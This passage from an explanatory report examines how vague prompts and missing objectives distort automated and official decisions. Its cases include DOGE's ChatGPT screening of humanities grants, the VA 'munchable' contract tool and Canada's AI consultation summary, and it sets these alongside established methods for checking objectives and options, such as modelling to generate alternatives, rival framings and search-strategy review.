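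These models are much weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, which would probably ask better questions. The experiment also scores the models only on ambiguities that two physicists recognized, so it can't show whether a model would notice one they overlooked.

### What AI and human reviewers noticed

AI reviewers may still be useful if they notice different things from people. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human reviews of 72 student projects from a graduate statistics course at the University of Michigan. The students had fitted models of hidden processes, such as the spread of a disease, to data collected over time. About five other students had reviewed each project, and the instructor had checked and combined their comments. Four agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with different instructions, then reviewed the same reports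 and code.

On average, each agent found only 32% to 36% of the problems that people had raised. Most of what the agents reported was missing from the human reviews. The agents were good at finding code that ran without error but calculated the wrong thing. In one project, the code compared reported cases with the number of people currently infected, when it should have used new infections. The human reviewers noticed that the model fitted badly and suspected its treatment of noise, while all four agents found the faulty line.

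All four agents missed 271 of the problems that people raised:

| Type of problem | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Argument and narrative | 79 | The type of model did not suit the question |
| Interpretation of results | 77 | A flat curve meant that the data could not determine a parameter |
| Presentation | 60 | A graph's time axis ran backwards |
| How to improve the model | 40 | Several epidemic waves called for a change in the model's structure |
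| Knowledge of the subject | 15 | Share prices did not account for stock splits |

Many of these comments concern whether the analysis answered a sensible question, which is where specification gaps arise. The agents could tell when a comparison was missing, but not when the type of model was wrong for the problem. Human reviewers missed more bugs, probably because few of them read and run the code. A team that replaced its human reviewers with these agents would have found more bugs but fewer badly chosen questions.

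The comparison is approximate. Another set of AI agents decided which comments matched, and when the researchers checked a sample by hand, they judged 75% of the matches clearly correct and 7.4% wrong. The researchers verified only some of the problems that only the agents had reported, so the agents' lists may include false alarms. Newer models may do better on interpretation.

Changing the instructions altered what the agents found but had no clear effect on how much their findings overlapped with people's. An agent with a checklist based on expert advice pointed out the lack of a simpler model for comparison in about 13 of the 16 projects from one semester, while an agent without a checklist never did. But the checklists seemed to draw the agents' attention away from other faults. For example, only the agent without a checklist noticed that one group of students had added immigration to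 their disease model but never rebuilt the model with the new code, so the change had no effect on the simulation.

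## Government reviews carried out by asking a language model

The physicists who got faulty code from an ambiguous request could rewrite the request and run the models again. In 2025, US officials asked language models equally ambiguous questions while deciding which grants and contracts to end. Their prompts were in ordinary English, so anyone who obtained one could see much of what it left out.

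### One question about humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds humanities work by historians, museums, archives and others. Outside experts review each application, staff and an advisory council make recommendations, and the chair decides. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. NEH staff went through every grant awarded since January 2021 and rated its connection to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable.

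In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House cost-cutting office, took over the review. Neither had previously worked in government or judged the merit of humanities projects. McMahon, the federal judge who later ruled against them, describes in detail what they did in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026).

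Fox first searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay". He then turned to grants that NEH staff had marked "not applicable", and gave their short descriptions to ChatGPT with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to start with yes or no and explain its answer, all in under 120 characters. Fox copied the replies into the spreadsheets that he and Cavanaugh used to choose which grants to end. In the first three days of April, DOGE ended more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million.

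### What the question left out

Fox did not define DEI for ChatGPT, and he admitted he was unsure how it interpreted the term. One dictionary that McMahon cites defines DEI as a set of values, policies and practices for treating people inclusively. That definition would cover a recruitment program but probably not a history of slavery. When a lawyer asked Fox how he decided what counted as a minority, he said he looked for a focus on "any ethnicity, culture, gender". Almost any humanities project could meet that test, but he and Cavanaugh applied it unevenly, keeping grants about a German philosopher and an Italian composer.

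The words "at all" removed any threshold. NEH staff had used a scale that separated a project about inclusion from one that mentioned it in passing, whereas ChatGPT had to answer yes or no. These are some of the projects for which it answered yes:

| Project | ChatGPT's reason |
|---|---|
| Whaling museum pavilion with a full-size whale skeleton | The museum wanted an "inclusive" experience |
| Restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany | It celebrates Dutch colonial architecture and culture |
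| Edition of all surviving inscribed Roman laws | It contributes to understanding Roman history and law |
| Digital copies of Boston Pops radio concerts | They share "valuable cultural heritage" |

McMahon chose these examples to show how incoherent the results were, so they don't indicate how often ChatGPT was wrong. Calculating an error rate would first require writing the definition that Fox left out. She also suspects that ChatGPT inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to say yes. That is plausible but untested, and ChatGPT did answer no for some grants.

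The short descriptions limited what any answer could reveal. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox had not read the applications or looked at project websites, and that he considered the descriptions thorough. A description can be enough to identify a project's topic, but it is much less useful for judging the quality of the research, which the NEH's reviewers had assessed from the full applications.

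Fox did not ask the model about a project's merit or about the law. Congress had told the NEH to support work that reflects the country's cultural diversity, including the culture of minority and tribal communities, and to give particular regard to scholars and institutions that have traditionally been underrepresented. For some projects, a yes was therefore a reason to provide funding, but DOGE treated it as a reason to withdraw funding. Fox also did not ask whether grantees had broken the terms of their grants, as they had in the few earlier terminations that a senior NEH official could recall.

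ChatGPT answered the question differently for two military veterans' projects. It answered yes for a discussion series about Chinese American veterans, because the series would recognize their contributions. It answered no for a program in which veterans and other West Texans would read war literature, because the program "focuses on veterans". This comparison resembles the doctors' check of the liver score, in which they changed one input, but the two project descriptions differed in more than ethnicity. A stricter test would have changed only the words "Chinese American" and asked again.

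Asking the model a better question might not have saved many grants. DOGE's lists of grants to cancel had about 1,477 entries, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived. McMahon counts 1,057 grants that ended solely because of a DEI label, which leaves roughly 400 that ended without one, so not having the label did little to protect a grant. The NEH's acting chair, Michael McDonald, testified that the aim was to start with as clean a slate as possible.

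### How the court treated the prompt

Three scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several grantees sued. On May 7, 2026, McMahon ruled for them on three grounds:

- DOGE had no legal power to end the grants, because Congress had given authority over them to the NEH's chair.
- Ending grants for their perceived viewpoint, or for their association with the Biden administration, violated the First Amendment.
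- Selecting grants by race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection.

She did not decide the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute under which courts can ask whether an agency considered the alternatives.

The finding on DOGE's authority did not depend on the prompt. McDonald knew the subject and could see that some of the one-line explanations in the spreadsheet made no sense, though he did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT. On April 1 he told Fox that a project should keep its funding if its explanation showed no DEI component. In the same email he acknowledged that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice, and he could not correct the errors himself.

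The prompt was evidence of motive for the constitutional claims. McMahon called the question an ideological filter whose only purpose was to find viewpoints the government wanted to suppress. The wording alone does not prove that, because an agency could ask the same question to find out how much it spends on DEI. The officials' use of the answers is stronger evidence. Cavanaugh agreed that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list of grants to keep. Fox defended the label on a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which Black Americans were killed during Reconstruction, by saying, "It's focused on a singular race."

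In *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, Ascher (2026) argues that such blunt evidence of discriminatory intent is extremely rare in constitutional cases. But Ascher overstates ChatGPT's role by describing its output as the basis for ending more than 1,400 grants, since about 400 of them had no DEI label.

The government replied that Fox had used ChatGPT only to bring out the context in which a grant might relate to DEI. Fox called its answers an "intermediary step". This would have been a serious defence if he had sometimes overruled them, but neither he nor the government identified any grant he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation. McMahon held that a model's classifications become the government's own when officials adopt them as part of an official action.

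The government also argued that it does not have to pay for every kind of speech and that a new administration may change its priorities. McMahon agreed that the government could set lawful priorities for future grants. But in the Supreme Court cases the government relied on, Congress itself had limited what the money could support. Here, Congress had set no such limit and had asked the NEH to support many of the subjects that DOGE treated as disqualifying.

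More accurate labels would not have made the terminations lawful. McMahon reasoned that the government may not punish someone for a viewpoint it believes they hold, even if that belief is mistaken, so the sensible labels and the absurd ones had the same legal defect. Defining DEI would have fixed the question's wording, but officials would still have been looking for something they could not lawfully use.

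According to the Free Speech Center, McMahon permanently barred the government from enforcing the terminations. Grantees may have to sue separately in the Court of Federal Claims to get a court order for payment. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* records that the council appealed in August 2025 after an earlier decision dismissed some of its claims. It is unclear whether the government has appealed the 2026 ruling.

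### Contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs

DOGE's review of contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) used a much longer prompt but had some of the same faults. The VA provides health care through 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics. In February 2025 an executive order gave it 30 days to review its roughly 76,000 contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at DOGE, wrote a program that had a language model read contracts and mark some as "munchable", meaning that the VA could cancel them.

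ProPublica's *Inside the AI Prompts DOGE Used to “Munch” Contracts* analysed Lavingia's instructions to the model. He told it to keep contracts for direct patient care, such as a bedside nurse, and for necessary consultants whose work VA employees could not take over. He told it to look for "soft services", DEI, and work that employees could easily do. He gave some examples of patient care but did not define DEI, "core medical/benefits" or a necessary consultant.

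The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words, so nothing after the first few pages could affect its answer, however important it was. Other OpenAI models could process more than 50 times as much text, but Lavingia told ProPublica that he had to use an older model because the VA already had a contract for it.

This limit probably explains why the undefined term DEI had such different effects at the two agencies. At the NEH it led to many cancellations, while at the VA the model flagged very few contracts for DEI. A grant description summarizes the project, but experts told ProPublica that the first pages of a contract are unlikely to mention DEI.

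The "direct patient care" criterion caused more problems. The model marked several contracts for internet service as munchable because they were "multiple layers removed" from patients. Distance from the patient was a poor proxy for how much the VA needed a contract, since a hospital depends on many services that involve no contact with patients. It would have been more useful to ask whether care could continue safely without the contract.

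In another case the model reported "not found" for every detail of a contract and still marked it munchable, on the grounds that it had no evidence of essential medical work. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients, and its text described them as critical safety devices. A person with so little information could have asked for the rest of the contract, but the program treated the missing information as a reason to cancel.

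The instructions also did not require the model to check whether the VA had enough staff to take over the work. The model flagged more than 500 contracts on the grounds that VA employees could do the job, although the VA had a hiring freeze and officials wanted to cut around 80,000 jobs. Lavingia conceded that outside companies might do some of this work better. In its main investigation, ProPublica reported that the VA had not explained how it would bring services in-house while cutting staff.

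Some of the faults were ordinary execution errors. The model reported that about 1,100 contracts were worth $34 million each, when some were worth only thousands of dollars. A public database already had the correct figures, so the program did not need a language model to find them.

Lavingia acknowledged mistakes, blamed them partly on a lack of time and proper tools, and said he had known others would check his list. According to Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool To ‘Munch’ Veterans Affairs Contracts*, VA press secretary Pete Kasperowicz called the review a "commonsense precedent" and said employees reviewed contracts several times before canceling any. The department also said its decisions would free billions of dollars for veterans' health care and benefits.

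Human review is a better defence at the VA than it was at the NEH, because VA staff had the authority to reject the program's suggestions, and Lavingia says they corrected the wrong contract values. A contract labelled "munchable" was therefore not necessarily cancelled. It is unclear how often reviewers overruled the program, or how many of the VA's cancellations began with it. ProPublica reported that two senators asked the department's inspector general to investigate the cancellations and the use of AI.

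### Reading a prompt as a specification

These prompts were easier to inspect than the objectives in the medical cases. It can be hard to find out what a commercial risk score predicts, but anyone who reads Fox's question can see that it doesn't define DEI. A reviewer who doesn't know how a language model works can also check whether the model is allowed to say it lacks information, what material comes with the question, and whether the instructions mention everything that should affect the decision.

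The outputs are still necessary, because the prompt does not show how a model will interpret an undefined term. Brandon Roberts, a ProPublica journalist who worked on the VA story, told the investigative journalism network GIJN that the prompt was long, confusing and ambiguous. He and his colleagues also had the program's results, which showed them where the mistakes occurred.

ProPublica found that all the clarifications Lavingia had added to the prompt in response to past errors concerned contracts that the model had failed to flag. He thought he had probably added some of them because a colleague complained that the program was not aggressive enough. If people correct only the missed cancellations, each revision is likely to make the program flag more contracts, including ones the VA needs.

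Outsiders can do this only if they can get the prompt. Lavingia published his online. In the NEH case, the government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. Evidence of its use emerged only after McMahon ordered a fuller search, which produced about 3,700 more documents.

### Canada's search for common themes

Language models can also leave out what matters when officials use them only to summarize opinions. In October 2025, Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) asked the public what to include in a new national AI strategy. Its *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) reports that over 11,300 participants gave more than 64,600 responses to 26 questions. The 28 members of an expert task force contributed 32 reports. The ministry used four language models to read the submissions and "identify common themes", and published its summary on February 2, 2026.

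A common theme can hide a disagreement. Suppose five of ten experts want new rules immediately, and the other five think new rules would drive companies away. "Experts stressed the importance of getting regulation right" is true of all ten, but it doesn't help a minister decide whether to introduce new rules.

Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, argues that this happened to the experts' advice. Several of his examples are about hard choices:

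- The experts said that Canada was already good at research but bad at turning it into successful businesses. The summary presented research, adoption and other aims as parallel priorities.
- Some experts thought that grants protected companies from competition, and wanted the government to buy their products instead. The summary did not engage with this.
- Some experts wanted regulation quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow the use of AI and hurt Canadian companies. The summary treated trust as a goal on which everyone agreed.

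Geist uploaded the 32 reports to ChatGPT and Perplexity and asked for the major themes and the areas of disagreement. The ministry had described its task as finding common themes, so it is unsurprising that his summaries contained more disagreement. This suggests that the question affects the summary, but the comparison cannot isolate that effect because the models, editors and purposes also differed. Geist also does not describe checking the chatbots' summaries against the full reports.

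Officials may have done much of the softening themselves, and could have written an equally bland summary without any AI. BetaKit's *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start* quotes the ministry's explanation that human reviewers "validated and refined" the AI analysis, and that the published report included text paraphrased or taken directly from the models' output. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* points out that the summary's conclusions echoed much of what the prime minister and the AI minister had already been saying. Geist himself blames "government-speak" and doubts that the government wanted to hear the advice.

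Looking for common themes also didn't remove every difference of opinion. According to BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation*, the government's summary suggested that the public's priorities varied widely. BetaKit counted keywords in the public responses and found that ethical harms mattered to people about as much as economic growth. Keyword counts are a useful check on the balance of topics, but they can't show whether two people who mention regulation want more of it or less.

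The ministry could help settle the question by publishing its prompts and the models' unedited output. If the disagreements appear in the output but not in the report, officials removed them. If they don't appear in the output, the ministry could run the same models on the same documents and ask for disagreements. If the models then produced them, that would be good evidence that the original prompts were at fault.

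The ministry could simply have had someone read the expert reports. They came to 348 pages, and a BetaKit reporter read them all, as Pixel Envy's *Engagements on Canada’s Next A.I. Strategy* notes. The ministry had a much better reason to use AI for the 64,600 public responses, which it said would otherwise have taken many months to analyse.

Even a perfect summary would have covered only the people who took part. The public had 30 days to respond, and Scassa argues in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that short deadlines favour those with time and resources. About 35% of the participants came from information technology and cybersecurity, according to the web page for ISED's *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy*.

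## Technical methods for checking the objective and the options

Canada's consultation left out people who didn't respond, and even people who respond may forget much of what matters to them. Decision researchers, energy planners and librarians have dealt with such omissions for decades, mostly without AI in mind. Their methods also apply to AI systems because they examine the question and the list of options, which somebody has to supply whatever program produces the answer.

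### Asking people what they left out

Decision researchers use "objective" more broadly than engineers do, to mean anything a person wants from a choice, such as a short commute or a good salary. If nobody thinks of an objective, it will probably be missing from the formula that a system optimizes.

In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) tested how well people can list their own objectives. They asked business students to write down everything relevant to choosing a business school, a decision the students had already made. Each student then ticked the objectives that mattered to them on a master list of about 30, and matched the ticked items to their own entries. A ticked item with no match was something the student cared about but had overlooked.

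In another experiment, students who were looking for summer internships had a week to think about their objectives, with a reminder halfway through and encouragement to consult other people. The average numbers barely changed:

| | School choice, full-time students | School choice, executive students | Internship choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with usable answers | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Objectives ticked as relevant | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
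| Listed without help | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Overlooked | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |

So people overlooked slightly more than half of their objectives, and many of the overlooked ones were important to them. The internship students rated the objectives they had overlooked 6.8 out of 9 on average, compared with 7.4 for the ones they had listed. The executive students ranked their ten most important objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves, and 35% of them had overlooked the objective they ranked first.

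A master list may tempt people to tick things they hardly care about. Bond and colleagues reply that the students were anonymous and gave the overlooked objectives high ratings. The researchers also added an objective, mentoring other employees, to the internship ratings, and it scored only 2.9. But that item was never on the list the students ticked, so its low score shows only that they rated the items carefully. Some items on the internship list also overlap, such as improving a résumé and becoming more attractive to employers, which may inflate the number overlooked. A third of the executive students missed their own top objective, and that result is harder to dismiss.

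Keeney had found something similar in 1995, while helping the disk-drive maker Seagate set objectives for a new software business. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompted them with questions about customers, shareholders and society, and sent them their lists to correct. The combined list had 39 specific objectives, but the average executive had named only 14. Forgetting may not explain the whole gap, because the executives approved the combined list as a group and some may not have cared about every item.

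In follow-up experiments on ways of prompting people, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010, *Improving the generation of decision objectives*) found that people listed more objectives, of equal quality, when they saw the names of categories to think about. Telling people that important objectives were missing and challenging them to do better also worked. Showing them sample objectives helped less.

A team can use these findings to check an AI system's objective. Everyone the system affects, or a sample of them, works alone to list what matters to them. The team then warns them that their lists are probably incomplete and offers headings such as safety, cost and delay. It merges the lists, asks everyone to tick and rate items on the merged list, and compares the highly rated items with what the system optimizes.

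None of these experiments tested whether longer lists lead to better decisions. Finding an omission also doesn't oblige anyone to fix it, as the patients who objected to the liver score's five-year limit found. In *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026) describe planning a carbon-free energy supply for a large German university. They interviewed 16 people, using a master list as a prompt, and several said the supply's technical reliability was important. The model did not represent reliability, so the later evaluation left it out.

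### Looking at options that are almost as good

Planners may never get a complete list of objectives, so a method that works without one is useful. Brill (1979) argued in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning* that when a model omits something, the best plan may be one that the model ranks as inferior. He wanted planners to use optimization to produce several alternatives and to stimulate their own ideas.

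Suppose a region must meet its electricity demand with gas power at 9.8 per unit, wind power at 10, or a mix of the two. A program that minimizes cost will choose only gas, although wind costs only about 2% more. If gas has a drawback that the program doesn't count, such as air pollution, and that drawback is worth more than 0.2 per unit, wind is the better choice.

To find alternatives like this, planners first solve the problem as usual, which gives a minimum cost C. They then turn cost from an objective into a limit:

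cost of plan ≤ (1 + ε) × C

Here ε is the slack, the extra cost they are willing to consider. Within this limit, they can have the program maximize or minimize anything else they like. In the example, a plan with w units of wind costs 98 + 0.2w, so the limit allows up to 490ε units of wind, and never more than the 10 units the region needs:

| Slack | Most wind allowed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 units |
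| 1% | 4.9 units |
| 2% | 9.8 units |
| 5% | 10 units |

Planners still have to decide what to maximize or minimize. In *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, Brill, Chang and Hopkins (1982) developed a method called Hop, Skip and Jump, which minimizes the use of whatever appeared in earlier plans. With a slack of 5%, it would switch directly from all gas to all wind. On a land-use problem from a regional planning commission, the method produced plans that met the stated targets but used the land in very different ways.

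Energy planners often just find the smallest and largest amount of each technology that the limit allows. For a European power system with ambitious climate targets, Neumann and Brown (2019), in *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model*, found many different designs within 0.5% of the lowest cost. The system could do without onshore wind for 4% extra, or without solar power for 10%. Hajikazemi and Steinke (2026), in *G-ORACLE*, allowed 5% extra cost in another European model, and some of their ranges were very wide:

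| Technology | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Onshore wind | 236 GW | 535 GW |
| Fixed solar panels | 184 GW | 1,290 GW |
| Gas turbines | 220 GW | 366 GW |
| Battery storage | 0 GWh | 2,336 GWh |

Planners cannot choose a value from each row independently, because a design with very little wind needs more of something else. Neumann and Brown (2021) point out in *Broad Ranges of Investment Configurations for Renewable Power Systems* that this procedure explores the extremes of only one technology at a time.

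G-ORACLE also maps the combinations, and it measures how much of the map is still unexplored. The program maintains an inner shape, which joins the designs found so far, and an outer shape, which contains every design within the cost limit. At each step, it takes the corner of the outer shape furthest from the inner one and finds the design within the limit that is nearest to that corner. It uses that design to enlarge the inner shape and trim the outer one. With eight technologies, the gap between the shapes shrank to 4% of each technology's range after 247 steps. Simpler methods, including Hop, Skip and Jump, have no such measure, so the user has to guess when to stop.

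Bergup and colleagues generated 691 designs for the university, costing up to 30% more than the cheapest, and scored them on 11 measures from the interviews, such as running costs, land use and truck deliveries. Eleven participants then said how much each measure mattered to them. The cheapest design ranked between 50th and 200th, depending on the participant, and was in the top tenth for only three of them. The exact ranks mean little, since they depend on which other designs the program happened to generate, but most participants evidently wanted things that the cheapest design did not provide. Every participant's top tenth used deep geothermal heat and waste heat from the data centre at full capacity.

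This works only if the better option lies within the slack. Suppose wind cost 10.7 per unit of power, and gas cost 9.8 plus 1 in harm from air pollution. Wind would be slightly better, at 10.7 against 10.8, but an all-wind plan would cost 9% more than gas before counting the harm, so a planner who allowed 5% slack would not see it.

The results also depend on which features the planners choose to vary. Computing every feasible design would take too long, so modellers choose these features without knowing which trade-offs matter most in practice (Lombardi and Pfenninger, 2024, *Human-in-the-loop MGA to generate energy system design options matching stakeholder needs*). Lombardi and Pfenninger suggest showing people a first batch of designs and using their preferences to direct the next search, though they tested this only in a synthetic experiment on Portugal's energy system. Bergup and colleagues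 instead varied the designs along the objectives from their interviews. This produced a wider range of results for investment cost, staffing, technical difficulty and campus space than varying one technology at a time.

Neither approach can add an option that the model lacks. People at the university suggested using heat from a nearby wastewater plant and building a heat store. The researchers had no cost data for these options, so none of the 691 designs includes them.

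### Solving the problem under rival objectives

When people agree on what they want but not on how to measure it, planners can write several versions of the objective, called rival framings, solve the problem under each, and score every solution under the others.

In *Rival framings*, Quinn, Reed and colleagues (2017) did this for the four largest reservoirs in Vietnam's Red River basin. Full reservoirs generate more electricity, while emptier ones have room to hold back floods that threaten Hanoi, where the dikes are 13.4 metres high. Farms downstream also need the water.

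Vietnam's agriculture ministry wanted conservative operating rules, particularly for floods, and one of the four framings looked extremely cautious. It simulated 50 periods of 20 years each and applied a penalty that rose steeply once the river passed 11.25 metres. It averaged the penalty over each period, then judged each set of operating rules by the average for its worst period. Another framing used 1,000 simulations of a single year and looked at the flood level that only 1% of years exceed.

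The rules produced under the cautious framing seemed acceptable when judged only by that framing's own measures. When the researchers scored them under the other framings, several let a once-in-a-century flood over the dikes. The same rules did well on hydropower in every framing because they kept the reservoirs full.

Averaging damage over 20 years had hidden the danger of rare disasters. A set of rules that causes 5 units of damage every year has the same average as one that causes none for 19 years and 100 in the twentieth. Looking at the worst of 50 periods didn't help, because that figure was unstable. When the researchers tested the rules on 100 times as many simulated periods, nearly all of them did worse on flood damage, and some changed places in the ranking.

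Rules from the 1% framing protected Hanoi better but produced less electricity. That framing also measured how long the river stayed above 6 metres, which revealed another conflict. To keep the highest floods down, operators have to release water earlier and let the river run moderately high for longer.

The method mainly produces a table with a row for each solution and a column for each framing's measures. A solution that does well in its own framing's columns and badly in the others needs an explanation. The label audit of the American care-management software produced such a table by scoring models trained on cost and on illness against each other's labels. The designers of the UK liver score could have made one by ranking patients under limits of five, ten and twenty years. They would have needed assumptions about the later years, but even rough ones would have shown how much the ranking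 depended on the limit.

Comparing rival framings can take a lot of computing time, about 2.1 million hours in the Red River study. Comparing framings also cannot reveal anything that all of them leave out. All four in the study assumed that the river's flow would keep its historical pattern, so comparing them could not show what a changing climate would do. When the framings disagree, somebody still has to decide which measure of flooding matters most.

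### Testing an option that experts already like

The known-option test is cheaper and needs no new optimization. Somebody picks an option that experts consider good, preferably before seeing the system's answer, and asks whether the system could have represented it. If so, they check whether it meets the constraints and work out its score. The result helps to locate the fault:

| Result | Likely explanation | Example |
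|---|---|---|
| The system cannot represent the option | The search space is too small | A disordered crystal in a database of ordered ones |
| The option scores worse than the system's answer | The objective omits something, or the experts are wrong | A young patient whom surgeons would put first for a liver |
| The option scores better than the system's answer | The search never reached it | A good fire station site across the river |

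This test would have found the fault in the machine translation model whose most probable output was often empty, and it would not have needed an exact search. It would have compared the model's probability for a good human translation with its probability for an empty output. For more than half the sentences, the empty output would have had the higher probability.

Past events also provide options that are known to be possible. Trutnevyte (2016), in *Does cost optimization approximate the real-world energy transition?*, compared how the British electricity system developed between 1990 and 2014 with the cheapest path a model could find for the same years. The total costs differed by 9% to 23%, depending on the assumptions. A planner in 1990 who considered only paths within 5% of the cheapest would therefore have excluded the path Britain took.

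The country's path wasn't necessarily a good one. Governments and companies may have cared about things the model left out, or they may have made mistakes or been surprised by events, and the cost difference alone can't show which. Expert opinion has the same weakness. When experts disagree with a system, the test identifies a specific case to examine, but people still have to work out which is right.

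Repairs can also be too narrow. If the fire station planner learns about the rail depot and adds it to the list, the program will pass the test next time, but the list will still leave out every other plot that the council doesn't own. The planner needs to add all of those plots. The test also covers only options that somebody already knows about. In mathematics, a prover that tries to prove a statement's negation can sometimes avoid this limit by finding a counterexample that nobody had thought of.

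### Estimating what a search missed

Checking for a known option can show that a search missed something, and comparing the search with a baseline such as random sampling can show that it explored too little. Researchers can estimate how much the search missed with capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. Ecologists catch, mark and release some fish, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

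Suppose two people search separately for studies on the same question. One finds 80 and the other finds 60, with 48 in common. The first person found 48 of the second person's 60 studies, or 80%. If the searches are independent, the first person probably found about 80% of all the studies there are, so the total is about 100:

estimated total = 80 × 60 / 48 = 100

Between them they found 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 studies, so both missed about 8.

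This figure is rough even when the searches are independent. By chance, the overlap could easily have been 44 or 52 instead of 48. The estimated number missed would then have been 13 or 4.

The error is much larger when both searches exclude the same studies. Suppose there are another 50 relevant studies in Chinese, and both people used only English-language databases. Their counts stay the same, so the estimate is still 8 missed studies, but the true number is 58.

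This can happen even if the searches don't completely exclude anything. Suppose there are 100 studies, 50 easy to find and 50 hard, and each person finds 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. On average, each finds 60 and the overlap is 45, which gives an estimated total of 80. Together they have found 75 studies, so they think they have missed 5 when they have missed 25. But if the two people deliberately search different sources, the overlap will be small and the estimate too high.

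Two AI systems may well leave out the same things, since their developers train them on much of the same text. Cang's two research agents both missed every peak that lay between whole numbers, and the four AI reviewers of student projects, all built on one model, overlooked many of the same problems. A second AI search that returns mostly the same results as the first is therefore weak evidence that little is missing. A different kind of search, such as asking a librarian or following up the reference lists of studies already found, would be more informative.

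The same reasoning works with more than two lists, and for objectives as well as studies. Only three of Seagate's 39 objectives were each named by only one of the 12 executives Keeney interviewed: recognizing employees' achievements, helping customers concentrate on their core business, and being a good corporate citizen. Leaving out one executive at random would have lost a quarter of an objective on average, so interviewing a thirteenth would probably have added little. But Keeney interviewed only executives, and a customer or a junior programmer might have named several objectives that none of the 12 had thought of.

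### Reviewing a search before running it

Medical researchers have a routine for catching some of these exclusions early. A systematic review tries to find every study on a question, usually with a search strategy a librarian has written. The strategy joins terms with AND, OR and NOT, and a missing term produces no error message. For example, a search for "fire station" AND "response time" will miss papers that say "firehouse" or "travel time" instead.

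A second librarian can therefore review the strategy before anyone relies on it. A common checklist, known as PRESS (Peer Review of Electronic Search Strategies), has the reviewer look at six things:

- whether the strategy matches the research question
- whether AND, OR and NOT are in the right places
- the subject headings, which are standard labels that databases attach to articles
- the ordinary words and synonyms
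- spelling and syntax
- limits, such as a date range or a language

Checking the last item could have revealed the missing Chinese studies, because a language limit is visible in the search strategy but not in the results. A limit caused by the choice of databases is easier to overlook, so the reviewer should ask about that too. Librarians also use a version of the known-option test. They collect some studies that certainly belong in the review and check that the strategy finds them. If it misses one, they look for the term that would have caught it.

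This review checks the search against the research question, so it won't find a fault in the question itself. A reviewer with the same training as the author may also accept the same conventions without noticing them.

If a language model writes the search strategy, a librarian can review it in the same way, since people can still read it and run it again. An AI system that searches on its own and returns only a list of papers is harder to check. The reviewer needs a record of what it searched for, where it looked and what it rejected. Without that record, the reviewer can still test whether the system finds studies the reviewer already knows.

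A search of the right collection can still fail if the software misses a match, as happened when Microsoft's researchers checked whether MatterGen's tantalum chromium oxide was new. They could have caught this weakness beforehand by giving the software ordered versions of some well-known disordered compounds and counting how many it matched to the originals.

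## Legal and regulatory duties to examine the question

When a US federal agency makes or repeals a rule, a court can examine whether the agency overlooked something important. Agencies also usually have to compare a proposed dam or runway with other options before approving it. Most of this law is older than modern AI, and it applies whatever tools an agency uses.

### The airbag rule that nobody discussed

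The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to phase in passive restraints, which protect people who don't buckle up. Carmakers could install either airbags or automatic seatbelts, which stay attached to the door. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the department's road safety agency, expected airbags in 60% of new cars.

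By 1981 it was clear that carmakers would put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and that owners could easily detach most of these belts and leave them off. NHTSA decided that the requirement, which would cost about $1 billion, might save few lives, and repealed it.

The Court pointed out that even if detachable belts were useless, that was only a reason to stop accepting them as a way to comply. Carmakers would then have had to install airbags, which NHTSA still considered effective. But the agency's explanation never discussed an airbags-only rule. NHTSA had in effect asked only whether to keep the existing rule or drop it. Dropping it may have been the better of those two options, but the agency did not consider amending the rule.

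Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside a decision that is "arbitrary and capricious". The justices listed four faults that would normally make a rule so:

- The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.
- It "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem".
- Its explanation contradicts the evidence it had.
- Its explanation is too implausible to reflect expertise or a difference of opinion.

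The second fault covers overlooked facts as well as options. NHTSA had treated a detached automatic belt like an ordinary one because both require the driver to do something, overlooking that an automatic belt, once reattached, works on every later trip without being fastened again. This difference could have mattered a good deal, since between 20% and 50% of motorists wore belts some of the time. Four of the nine justices thought NHTSA had explained its doubts about detachable belts well enough, but all nine agreed that it should have considered airbags.

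Quoting an earlier case, the Court said an agency does not have to consider "every alternative device and thought conceivable by the mind of man". NHTSA clearly had to consider airbags, though, because the existing rule already allowed them. The Court sent the decision back for further consideration without ordering NHTSA to require airbags, and a better explanation might have justified the same repeal. According to a later brief by the U.S. Department of Justice, the Secretary of Transportation instead required passive restraints in all new cars, phased in over four years from September 1986.

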